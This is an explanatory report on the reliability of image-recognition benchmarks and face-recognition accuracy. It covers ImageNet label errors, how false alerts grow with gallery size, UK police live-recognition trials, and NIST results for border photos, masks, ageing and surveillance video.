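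Five of the researchers then trained for the test on other ImageNet pictures. They wrote a 400-page guide to the classes, took advice from a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience, and could look at 100 example pictures per class. Each of them labelled 1,000 ImageNet images, mixed with 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four of the study's authors had collected in much the same way as the original. These are the results on the original ImageNet images, with one answer per image:

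| | All classes | Without dogs | Objects only | Images people labelled within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a common older network | 84.2% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Best network of 2020 | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 94.2% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 98.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 97.3% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
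| Person E | 97.3% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 99.5% |

On all 1,000 classes, the best network scored higher than two people and lower than three, but most of the differences were too small to rule out chance. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, all five people scored higher than the network, the best of them by four points, or about 24 pictures. Ten of the 2,000 images were misidentified by all five people, and these showed nine dogs and a monkey. All 72 networks failed on 27 images, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup and a nail. Only two images, both containing dogs, were misidentified by every person and every network.

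The people in this test had some advantages. They were the researchers themselves, they helped decide which answers were right, and three of them had seen the test images during the earlier review. Those three avoided the images for six months before training. Persons D and E had never seen the images and still beat the best network, so memory does not explain the result. But all five were specialists with a 400-page guide, so their scores reflect what people can learn to do. An untrained person would score far lower on the full list.

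By 2022 networks were almost as accurate as people at recognizing objects. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), a panel of five experts reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large Google network made on ImageNet images from the 2020 study. The panel decided that 298 of these (44 per cent) were not clear mistakes. For example, the network had answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel labelled "dough". It had also answered "taxi" for a plain yellow car, which the panel accepted after identifying the city from a bridge in the background and looking up its taxis. The review raised the network's multi-label accuracy from 96.3 to 97.9 per cent. On objects its accuracy reached 98.0 per cent, within the range of the five people in the 2020 study. The panel reviewed only images the network had missed, so the review could only raise its score. The panel judged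 41 per cent of the remaining mistakes to be obvious, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for some pieces of dough, but these occurred in under 1 per cent of the images.

### Wrong labels and overlapping classes

The panel's corrections concerned one network's mistakes, but there are problems with labels throughout the collection. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, blamed the way the builders had collected them. When a picture shows several objects, its label depends on which search found it. Because workers judged one suggestion at a time, they accepted "quill" for a feather boa and "passenger car" for a school bus. Some classes are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "laptop" and "notebook", and no one could tell their pictures apart. When annotators for *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) also checked other possible labels, they chose another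 label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40 per cent of the images.

Beyer and colleagues had networks propose several labels for each doubtful image, and five people judged the proposals side by side. The researchers then scored the original labels against the new ones, as they would a model's answers. The original labels scored 90.0 per cent and two leading networks scored 90.5 per cent, so the networks' answers agreed slightly more often with the labels people accepted.

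The networks had also learned the labellers' habits. A photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A model that picked at random among the right answers would match the official label "desktop computer" about 30 per cent of the time, but two of the leading networks matched it 71 per cent of the time. They can only have done so by learning which of several correct answers the labellers tended to choose, and this knowledge is useless outside ImageNet.

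The most thorough correction so far is ReImageNet, which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch, with suggestions from AI models. They first studied what each class contained, since the names can mislead. The "tiger cat" class, for example, included striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. They then drew a box around every listed object that stood out at first sight. They judged about 12 per cent of the original labels wrong, a figure that includes the 3.8 per cent of images that show nothing on the list. A third of the images had more than one right label. One supposed Saharan horned viper was a sidewinder, an American snake, which the annotators confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

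Other estimates of the share of wrong labels vary. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, put it at 6 per cent or more. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, set aside images on which the ReImageNet annotators were unsure and got 15.7 per cent using Beyer and colleagues' labels and 11.1 per cent using ReImageNet's. The two sets of labels agree on whether the original label is right for only 86 per cent of images. All these figures are far above the 0.3 per cent that Russakovsky and colleagues found in 2014, probably partly because a label can look acceptable by itself but wrong beside a better one. The ReImageNet annotators also ignored objects that did not stand out, so they may have rejected some labels that were correct for small objects.

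Wrong labels matter most among the pictures that look hardest. Guo examined the 1,892 validation images that 66 networks all got wrong. Of those the ReImageNet annotators could decide, 61 per cent had a wrong label, and only 11 per cent were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no network named anything in the picture. A harder test built from the images that every network fails would therefore contain mostly labelling mistakes.

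### What a score of 91 per cent can mean

Suppose that a test has 1,000 images, each with one right answer, and that 50 of the labels (5 per cent) are wrong. A model matches the label on 910 images, so its score is 91 per cent. Its true error rate depends on what it answered for the 50 mislabelled images:

| Answers on the 50 mislabelled images | Mistakes on the other 950 | Mistakes on the 50 | True error rate |
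|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer every time | 40 | 0 | 4% |
| 17 right, 17 matching the wrong label, 16 wrong in another way | 57 | 33 | 9% |
| The wrong label every time | 90 | 50 | 14% |

In the top row, all 910 matches are on correctly labelled images, and the model makes 40 mistakes. In the bottom row, 50 of the 910 matches are with wrong labels, so only 860 are correct. From the score alone, we can therefore tell only that the model gets between 4 and 14 per cent of the images wrong.

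A model trained on labels collected in the same way as the test labels can learn and repeat the same mistakes. Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet. Their figures imply that, where the annotators had replaced the old label, EVA-02 still gave the old label at least 33 per cent of the time and the new one 34 per cent of the time. This is close to the middle row, in which the true error rate equals the apparent one. EVA-02's score therefore hardly changed when Volkov and colleagues switched to the new labels. Some of the old labels may have been right, since the annotators were not experts on snakes or birds.

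### Today's scores

EVA-02 has the highest ImageNet score on the leaderboard of timm, a widely used public library of image models. Volkov and colleagues compared it with other models on the 48,114 images that show at least one listed object:

| Model | How it answers | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Picks a class, after training on ImageNet | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Picks a class, after training on ImageNet | 89.8% | 90.5% |
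| SigLIP 2 | Matches the image to the closest class name | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Answers in text | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | Answers in text | 71.0% | 77.0% |

ImageNet scores still distinguish weak models from strong ones, and models trained on its labels from those that were not, but they are no longer much help in ranking the best models. Beyer and colleagues tested a version of EfficientNet-L2 in 2020, and the current leader scores less than one point higher on the new labels. With 48,114 images, that lead is too large to be chance, but it is far smaller than the 14 per cent of images on which two careful relabellings disagree.

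The low scores of GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are harder to interpret. Both are vision-language models, which take images and text together. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4 with stronger models. The two models gained most from the corrected labels, as one would expect of models that had not learned the quirks of ImageNet's labels. But bad labels explain only part of the gap. On the 28,685 images with a single label that the annotators confirmed, GPT-5.4 scored 80.9 per cent and EVA-02 96.9 per cent. The rest of the gap may come from weaker knowledge of breeds and species, or from the difficulty of matching a free-form answer to one of 1,000 official names. Where recognising an object depended on reading text in the picture, Qwen3-VL's score rose to 91.6 per cent, while some networks without language training did worse than usual.

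Networks are still less accurate on toys, drawings and other likenesses of objects, as they were in 2014. EVA-02 scored 87.3 per cent on these images, about four points below its result for all images with one label. For EfficientNetV2, another network trained on ImageNet, the gap was nearly ten points.

### How long people need to look

Even with perfect labels, a high score means less if most of the pictures are easy. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) measured difficulty by how long people need to see a picture. The researchers took 4,771 images of 50 kinds of household object, about half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, a set of photographs that people took in their own homes. They showed each image for 17, 50, 100, 150 and 250 milliseconds and for 10 seconds, followed immediately by a scrambled pattern to stop the viewer from processing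 the image further. The viewer then chose one of 50 names, with no time limit. Seven people saw each image at each duration, which gave about 200,000 answers. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half the viewers named it correctly.

Nearly 90 per cent of a typical benchmark score comes from easy images, which people can recognise after a brief look. These show a typical example of the object in plain view. Hard images, which people need longer to recognise, show unusual examples, poor lighting, blur or something in the way. The networks' accuracy fell steeply as the minimum viewing time people needed rose. Larger versions of most networks improved on the easy images but hardly at all on the hard ones. Accuracy fell least for CLIP, an early vision-language model.

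People given 10 seconds did well at every level of difficulty, partly because difficulty was measured by minimum viewing time, which an image has only if at least half the viewers recognised it at some duration. In the online experiment, slow screens probably showed the briefest images for about twice as long as intended. In a laboratory check with 12 people and a fast screen, accuracy at 17 milliseconds was half the online figure, and at 10 seconds it was close to 100 per cent. Mayo and colleagues cropped each image around its object, so they did not test how well people or networks find things in clutter.

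Mayo and colleagues suspect that the usual way of checking labels removes hard photographs. If several workers must quickly agree on what a photograph shows, one with a dim or half-hidden object is likely to be left out, even if each worker could have recognised the object with a longer look.

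## Thresholds, gallery size and rare targets

A test made of easy pictures overstates how well a system will do in use, and a test with a small gallery can do the same. A single search of a national police file can involve 12 million comparisons, so even a rate of one false match per million comparisons would produce about 12 false matches. The number of false alerts therefore depends on the size of the gallery as well as the quality of the software. The share of alerts that are false also depends on how many of the wanted people are there to be found.

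### From one comparison to a whole search

Suppose the software searches for somebody who is not in the gallery. Each comparison with a stranger has a probability FMR of producing a false match, and so a probability 1 − FMR of correctly producing none. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that all N of them come out right is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. The search returns someone by mistake in every other case, so

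FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is well below one, this is very nearly N × FMR. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives both versions. The table applies the formula to galleries of different sizes, and its last column gives the FMR needed to keep FPIR at 0.3 per cent. NIST uses that limit in its search tests, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*.

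| People in the gallery | FPIR if FMR is 1 in a million | FMR needed for an FPIR of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 33 million |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 in 330 million |
| 12,000,000 | 99.999% | 1 in 4 billion |

With 12 million people in the gallery, an FMR of one in a million produces an average of 12 false matches per search, and almost every search produces at least one. Keeping FPIR at 0.3 per cent requires an FMR of about 2.5 in 10 billion, which is 4,000 times lower.

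Error rates for single comparisons don't show how false matches increase with gallery size. *MegaFace* (2015), an early large test, measured the verification accuracy of two algorithms as the number of added strangers rose from 10 to a million, and the error rates per comparison stayed the same. A developer can therefore quote the same false match rate to every customer, although a customer with a thousand times more faces in its gallery will get about a thousand times more false matches per search.

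A larger gallery contains closer lookalikes, so keeping false alerts down requires a higher threshold, which also rejects more genuine matches. In experiments by Pangelinan and colleagues, cited in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), the scores of the most similar strangers rose as the gallery grew, while the scores of genuine matches hardly moved. NIST saw the same rise when it ran 331,254 searches for people who were not enrolled, on galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people.

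### Why real comparisons are not independent

All N comparisons in a search use the same probe, so if that face resembles many others, or the software handles the picture badly, the search can return many false matches at once. If FMR averages one in a million and the gallery holds a million people, the formula gives an FPIR of 63 per cent. But if one person in ten causes all the false matches, at a rate of one in 100,000, a search for any of those people almost always returns a false match and a search for anyone else never does. FPIR is then only 10 per cent, although the average is still one false match per search. When probes differ like this, the formula overstates how many searches return false matches and understates how many false matches those searches return.

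The make-up of the gallery matters too, because software confuses people of the same sex, age and origin more often than people who differ. NIST's version of the formula therefore adds up the false matches expected from each group in the gallery. For example, a watchlist might hold 18,000 people, with invented false match rates of one in a million for people similar to the passer-by and one in 100 million for everyone else. If 9,000 people on the list are similar, FPIR is about 0.9 per cent. If only 900 are, it is about 0.1 per cent.

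Relatives and clerical errors limit what a stricter threshold can achieve. Among NIST's 12 million mugshots, some pairs of photos filed as different people get high similarity scores, which Grother attributes to twins, siblings and people filed under two identities. These pairs score as high as many genuine matches, so a threshold that excludes them also excludes many genuine matches.

The formula also fails for what NIST calls a "significant minority" of search algorithms, which do more than compare the probe with each face in turn. Some adjust the highest scores so that FPIR stays constant as the gallery grows. The lookalikes are still in the gallery, so this adjustment probably causes some missed matches. Only a test on a gallery of the right size can show how often algorithms in this minority raise false alarms.

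### Volunteers in a police crowd

Live facial recognition compares the faces that pass a street camera with a watchlist and alerts police officers to any match. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured how well one product does this. Two policing bodies commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, the United Kingdom's national measurement institute.

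*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how the laboratory collected the video to test software from NEC during five real police deployments in July and August 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Acting agencies and the police cadets supplied volunteers aged 12 to 76, who mixed with a crowd of roughly 132,000 passers-by. Most volunteers walked past the cameras ten times, and staff scanned a barcode on their lanyards after each walk, so the laboratory knew who should have appeared and when. The volunteers were to walk normally, without looking down at a phone. The days were sunny, and some volunteers wore hats and sunglasses.

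The 2026 test used 401 of these volunteers and about 4,000 walks. The laboratory replayed the video through Corsight's software twice. For the first replay, the watchlist held the volunteers' photographs and about 180,000 filler images, which were police custody photographs of other people. Any walk on which the software named the right volunteer counted towards TPIR. For the second replay, the laboratory removed the volunteers' photographs, so every alert for a volunteer was false. It ignored alerts for the rest of the crowd, since nobody knew who those people were.

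| Threshold | TPIR | False alerts in about 4,000 walks | FPIR, watchlist of 18,000 | FPIR, watchlist of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | under 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |

At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software recognised volunteers on 89 per cent of their walks. Seven false alerts in about 4,000 walks is one in every 570 walks, or about one false match per 100 million comparisons. If the false match rate were one in a million, as is common in verification tests, even the watchlist of 18,000 would trigger a false alert for nearly 2 per cent of the crowd.

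The laboratory calculated the rates for the two smaller watchlists, rather than measuring them, by dividing the rate for 180,000 images by 10 and by 100. This assumes that FPIR is close to N × FMR. If Corsight's software adjusts its scores to the size of the gallery, as some algorithms do, the true rates for the smaller watchlists would be higher than calculated.

A larger problem is that the seven false alerts came from only three people. The laboratory's figures for each group of volunteers imply that one woman set off five of them in ten walks past the camera. Without her, the estimated false alert rate for a watchlist of 18,000 would have been about one in 20,000 instead of one in 5,700. Her case also shows that an average rate can hide large differences between people. Most people will never trigger an alert, but someone whose lookalike is on the list might trigger one every other time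 they walk past the camera.

The success rate has its own uncertainties. The laboratory took the volunteers' watchlist photographs on the day of their walks, in good light, whereas a wanted person's photograph may be years old, so 89 per cent may be too high for real use. On the other hand, the saved video had visible compression flaws that a live feed would lack. The rate also varied by place and day:

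| Deployment | TPIR, Corsight (threshold 55) | TPIR, NEC (threshold 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Street, 7 July | 84% | 90% |
| Oxford Street, 14 July | 91% | 91% |
| Oxford Street, 16 July | 85% | 83% |
| Piccadilly Circus, 28 July | 93% | 89% |
| Cardiff, 13 August | 91% | 94% |

Differences this large between days are unlikely to be due to chance, though some may arise because different volunteers took part each day. Corsight's worst day was an average one for NEC. NEC's software did worst on 16 July, when the street was most crowded. That day it recognised volunteers shorter than 170 centimetres on 77 per cent of their walks, against 91 per cent for taller ones. Mansfield suggests that other people were blocking the camera's view of the shorter volunteers. A force that tested either product on a single day could have misjudged its recognition rate by several percentage points.

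Overall, NEC's software also reached 89 per cent, with 12 false alerts compared with Corsight's seven. The difference is too small to rank the two products. Both did far better than an earlier version of NEC's software, which recognised about 72 per cent of people and gave a false alert for one passer-by in 1,000 with a watchlist of only 2,000 to 4,000.

Mansfield also ran about 4,000 searches with still photographs of the volunteers, including selfies and casual outdoor pictures. Every search ranked the right person first among 178,400 images. Yet 13 of the correct matches scored below 0.653, the highest score between a volunteer and a stranger, excluding a pair of identical twins, so no threshold could have accepted every correct match and rejected every stranger. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) has since used the same dataset to test Cognitec's software, which police use to search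 the UK's Police National Database.

### When few of the passers-by are wanted

A police officer who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right. Neither TPIR nor FPIR answers that, because the answer also depends on p, the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist:

share of alerts that are right = p × TPIR / [p × TPIR + (1 − p) × FPIR]

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera running Corsight's software at a threshold of 55. If 20 of them are on a watchlist of 18,000, the software recognises about 18 of the 20. The other 99,980 people trigger about 18 false alerts, a rate of one per 5,700 people. If only two people are on the list, there are still about 18 false alerts but only about two true ones.

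| Watchlist | Listed people among 100,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 20 | 18 | 18 | about half |
| 18,000 | 2 | 1.8 | 18 | 91% |
| 1,800 | 20 | 18 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 1,800 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | about half |

The software is equally accurate on listed people in all four rows. As a rule of thumb, about half the alerts are false when listed people make up the same share of the crowd as people who trigger false alerts.

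In the table, the smaller watchlist gives a higher share of correct alerts only if the same number of listed people still walk past. A force that cuts its list from 18,000 to 1,800 at random should expect two listed passers-by instead of 20. This moves it from the first row to the last, and half the alerts are false in both. The force gets a tenth as many false alerts, but also a tenth as many true ones. To improve the share that are correct, it has to keep the people most likely to pass that camera. The numbers of listed passers-by here are invented, and police alert records are a better guide to real ones.

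Changing the threshold has a bigger effect. With 20 listed people in the crowd and the watchlist of 18,000, lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 would find about one more of them and raise the number of false alerts from 18 to about 120. Raising it from 55 to 60 would find about half a person fewer on average and cut the false alerts to five, although that estimate of five is based on only two false alerts in the test. The College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, suggests an FPIR below one in 1,000 in most situations. That would permit up to 100 false alerts in this crowd, or five for every listed person present.

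### Adding strangers to a gallery

Investigators who search without a threshold face a related problem, because each stranger added to the gallery might outrank the right person. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this with IJB-S, a collection of surveillance videos of 202 people. They searched for faces from the videos in a gallery of good photographs of the same people, then added strangers from another collection:

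| People in the gallery | Right person ranked first | Right person in the top five | TPIR at an FPIR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202 | 62.0% | 68.2% | 46.1% |
| 1,202 | 56.1% | 61.6% | 43.7% |
| 5,202 | 51.1% | 57.3% | 40.8% |
| 10,202 | 48.4% | 55.1% | 38.0% |

The share of searches that ranked the right person first fell by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in the gallery. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* also cites Vareto and colleagues, who found a similarly steady decline each time the gallery grew by the same factor, in galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people. The added strangers in Kim and colleagues' experiment may have been easy to rule out because their pictures came from a different source. If so, a real gallery of that size would be harder to search.

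A larger gallery reduces accuracy far less when the probe is good. The best software misses fewer than one person in 1,000 when searching 12 million mugshots, while here 10,000 strangers were enough to push the hit rate below half. The right person scores far above nearly all strangers when the picture is clear, but only slightly above them when it is blurred.

These percentages also apply only when the person is in the gallery. Suppose investigators search for 100 people in the largest of these galleries and only half are enrolled. The right person then comes first in about 24 searches and a stranger in the other 76. *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes a way to spot the strangers, which works only if the gallery holds several photographs of each person. If the first-ranked person is the right one, their other photographs should rank high as well, while a lookalike may have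 only one that resembles the probe. A classifier trained on the ranks of these other photographs gave usable results with four face recognition systems, even on blurred probes and people in sunglasses.

### Why the winner of a small test can lose at scale

Accuracy cannot keep falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase in gallery size, because it would eventually drop below zero. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) derived a curve for forecasting accuracy in a large population from measurements in smaller ones. They were studying threats to privacy, so their work covers identifying people by writing style, phone records or web browser settings as well as by face.

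Their model treats a technique as something that gives each person a code. If four people in the gallery share a code, the technique has to guess among them and is right for one in four. Summed over everyone, accuracy equals the number of different codes in the gallery divided by the number of people. If πᵢ is the share of the population with code i, the expected accuracy in a gallery of n people is

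κ(n) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − πᵢ)ⁿ]

The bracket has the same form as the FPIR formula, and here it is the probability that at least one of the n people has code i. Nobody can list the codes for something like a face, so Rocher and colleagues describe them with two numbers, the average amount of information in a code and how unevenly people are spread over the codes. A few accuracy measurements are enough to estimate both. Under this model, a technique that correctly identifies 99 per cent of people in a gallery of 100 and 80 per cent in a gallery of 1,000 should correctly identify about 21 per cent in a gallery of 10,000.

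The unevenness explains how two systems can change places. Imagine that system A spreads people equally over 10,000 codes, while system B gives one person in ten the same useless code and everyone else a unique one:

| People in the gallery | Accuracy of system A | Accuracy of system B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 90% |

A test on 100 people reveals B's weakness because B fails often, whatever the size of the gallery. The same test can easily miss A's weakness, because 100 people rarely share any of A's 10,000 codes. In a gallery of 100,000 people, A has too few codes to give each person a different one.

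Real techniques differ in much the same way. Rocher and colleagues compared software that identifies authors by their writing with FaceNet, a face recognition network from Google. The two were about equally accurate among 100 people. The authorship software's accuracy dropped quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 candidates, while FaceNet's fell slowly. The model forecasts that FaceNet would correctly identify 62 per cent of people from one photograph in a gallery of all 7.53 billion people then alive.

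That last figure is little more than a guess. The largest gallery in the FaceNet measurements held a million faces, and the forecast is for a population more than 7,000 times larger. Across all the techniques based on machine learning, the typical forecasting error was 10 percentage points for a tenfold increase in size and 18 for a hundredfold increase. The model was more accurate than the other curves Rocher and colleagues tried for both increases, and it is more useful for warning that a technique's accuracy will fall sharply than for predicting an exact score. It also assumes that everyone is in the gallery, so it can't predict false alerts.

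Changing the threshold can also reverse the ranking of two systems. To hold the false positive identification rate at 1 per cent, a gallery of 100 requires a false match rate of one in 10,000, and a gallery of 10,000 requires one in a million. With the overlap between training and test data removed, Dai and colleagues' network failed on 1.65 per cent of genuine pairs at the looser setting and 19 per cent at the stricter one. A hypothetical network with failure rates of 3 per cent and 5 per cent at those settings would be less accurate in the small gallery but much more accurate in the large one. A buyer who plans to search 10,000 faces therefore needs results for a gallery of that size, at the false alarm rate they intend to allow.

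## Faces at a distance, at an angle, in poor light or years apart

Low error rates on mugshots depend on careful photography. NIST noted in 2020 that most of its mugshots were excellent photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present, and that accuracy fell on poorer webcam images. The best algorithms have since become almost as accurate on border webcam images, half-turned heads and adults photographed 12 years apart as on mugshots. They still fail often at unattended kiosks, on people whose stored photograph dates from childhood, and at distances of several hundred metres.

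### How a poor picture damages a match

An adult's eyes are about 6.3 centimetres apart. In a video picture 1,920 pixels wide, the eyes of somebody facing the camera are about 40 pixels apart if the scene is 3 metres across, and about 12 if it is 10 metres across. The software enlarges a small face to the size its network requires, but it estimates the extra pixels from neighbouring ones, so the enlargement adds no detail.

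Movement, poor focus and heavy video compression remove fine detail. A turned head hides part of the face and changes the apparent distances between the features still visible. Strong light from behind can leave a face so dark that the camera records almost no detail in it. Masks, hair and sunglasses cover features, while ageing and injury change the face itself.

These conditions all tend to move the embedding of a new photograph away from the embeddings of earlier photographs of the same person, which causes misses. Suppose two good photographs of one person have embeddings 40° apart, a similarity of 0.77. If blur increases the angle to 65°, the similarity drops to 0.42. The system would then miss the match at a threshold of 0.53, the one for one false match in a million in Dai and colleagues' corrected test, because the similarity is below it.

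Some conditions also raise the similarity scores between different people. Grother showed a face of only 32 by 24 pixels that received a high score against a stranger's. False matches and missed matches both became more common as the head turned further to the side. Tiny faces probably give the network too little detail to tell people apart, so the embeddings mostly reflect the blur, and very poor pictures of different people cluster together. If two such embeddings each lie within 25° of the centre of their cluster, they are at most 50° apart, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.64, enough for a false match at a threshold of 0.53.

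Unlike a tiny or sideways image, ageing does not generally make a person's face more like a stranger's. Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *NIST Symposium*, attribute misses to changes in appearance between two pictures of one person, including those caused by poor photography, ageing, injury and cosmetics. An operator who lowers the threshold to recover matches lost to ageing accepts more false matches, as with any lower threshold. Lowering it for tiny or sideways faces is riskier, because strangers' similarity scores have already risen.

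### Border lanes, side views and kiosks

Neurotechnology's copy of NIST's October 2026 verification results can be used to compare image types. The first column of results is for Neurotechnology's own algorithm in all six tests, while the best algorithm may differ from row to row.

| Comparison | False matches allowed | Neurotechnology | Best | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
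| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.23% | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa and border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border photographs, head angles at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.96% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.35% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border and kiosk photographs | 1 in 100,000 | 3.78% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

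Border officers take their photographs with webcams, often in a hurry and sometimes against a bright background. The eyes are 38 pixels apart on average, compared with 69 in visa photographs. Even so, the best algorithm misses fewer than three in 1,000 genuine pairs of border photographs. When it compares a border photograph with a visa photograph, a large difference in head angle raises its miss rate only from 0.14 to 0.24 per cent.

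The median algorithm misses about 17 times as many pairs of border photographs as the best one, but only about twice as many pairs of mugshots. The best result shows that most border photographs contain enough detail for a match, so a buyer with a poor border system may gain more from replacing the software than the cameras. Biometric Update reported that an Iris ID algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs in an earlier 2026 update, with a miss rate of 1.08 per cent, so dozens of developers had lower miss rates.

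At kiosks, the best algorithm misses one genuine pair in 30, even though NIST allows ten times as many false matches as in the border test. Travellers cooperate, but no officer is there to correct the picture. Many kiosk cameras photograph the face from above, some cut part of it off, and some pictures include other people. Because even the leading algorithms fail this often, missing or badly framed faces probably explain many of the errors, and better software cannot recover the part of a face outside the picture.

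Progress on the easier conditions has slowed. Between March 2023 and October 2026, the best miss rate fell from 0.32 to 0.28 per cent for pairs of border photographs and from 0.31 to 0.24 per cent for pairs with large differences in head angle. In 2023 NIST also tested press-style photographs of people who were not trying to face the camera. The best algorithm missed 2.93 per cent of those pairs with a false match rate of one in 100,000.

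Biometric Update's *Facial recognition getting better at handling modest angles and big smiles* described an earlier review in which most networks coped well with faces turned less than 60° to the side, but missed many more matches at wider angles. A small demonstration by Grother suggests that leading systems can now handle wider angles. Grother added a personal portrait from 2004 to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. Searches with a full profile from 2014 and with a photograph of the head tipped by 55° both ranked the portrait first with a high score. Three other pictures gave poorer results. One ranked the portrait first but with a weak score, one succeeded with only a single algorithm, which ranked it 15th, and one left it outside the top 50. Because the demonstration used one person's face, it shows that a match from a profile is possible but not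 how often it happens.

### Ageing, masks and twins

For adults, a gap of 12 years between photographs now makes little difference to the accuracy of the best software. Its miss rate is 0.19 per cent on mugshots taken at least 12 years apart and 0.20 per cent on mugshots overall. The rate may be slightly lower for the longer gap because the different-person pairs in that test were also at least 12 years apart, which could make strangers slightly easier to tell apart. The median algorithm still does worse on pairs with the longer gap.

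Children's faces change much faster than adults' do. Grother reported a test of software that Clearview AI submitted in February 2024, using 3.8 million searches of a gallery of 1.6 million air travellers. When the stored photograph was taken in a person's early teens and the new one ten years later, the software missed 15.5 per cent of females and 22.3 per cent of males. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60. Some other algorithms did much better, but an agency that keeps photographs for a decade can still expect many more misses for people photographed as teenagers than for those photographed as adults, and newer photographs would help more than a lower match threshold.

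To measure the effect of masks, NIST drew artificial ones on border photographs and compared them with unmasked visa photographs. In March 2023 the best algorithm missed 0.72 per cent of masked pairs, nearly five times the 0.15 per cent missed without masks, with one false match allowed per million comparisons in both cases. Drawn masks do not slip or cast shadows as real ones do, so misses could be more common in use. Masks can also make false matches more likely. Apple warns that wearing one further raises the chance of a false Face ID match among twins, siblings and young children.

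In one example from Grother and colleagues' material on twins and siblings, leading algorithms from Idemia and Paravision gave two relatives similarity scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. No practical threshold would exclude scores that high. In another example, ten algorithms compared a photograph of a woman with a gallery of 12 million mugshots that included her sister. All ten ranked the sister first, but the scores were weak enough that a high threshold could still prevent a false match.

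Fraternal twins add to the problem. They make up about 2.4 per cent of people in the United States, and more than half of the pairs are the same sex. They are no more genetically alike than other siblings, but they are the same age, which removes one difference that software might use to tell them apart. Grother and colleagues suggest adding an iris scan where confusing twins would have serious consequences, because the fine patterns in the iris differ even between identical twins.

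### People who are not posing for a camera

Surveillance video usually combines several of these problems. People walk, look down and pass behind one another, often without noticing the camera. But a video contains many frames, and the software needs only one or two good ones. It follows each person through the clip, picks or combines the most useful frames, and searches the gallery with the result.

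*Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* describes NIST's first large test of this kind, run in 2015. Eleven developers submitted 31 algorithms for the second test in 2024. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best miss rates from the two tests on the same footage. Because the number of passers-by in the older test was unknown, NIST fixed the total number of false alarms instead of a rate per person. The table converts that number into footage time.

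| Scene | People in gallery | One false alarm allowed per | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 18 minutes | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 48 minutes | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 1 hour | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 40 minutes | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 4.8 hours | 35% | 5% |
| Television journalism | 935 | 7 minutes | 62% | 20% |

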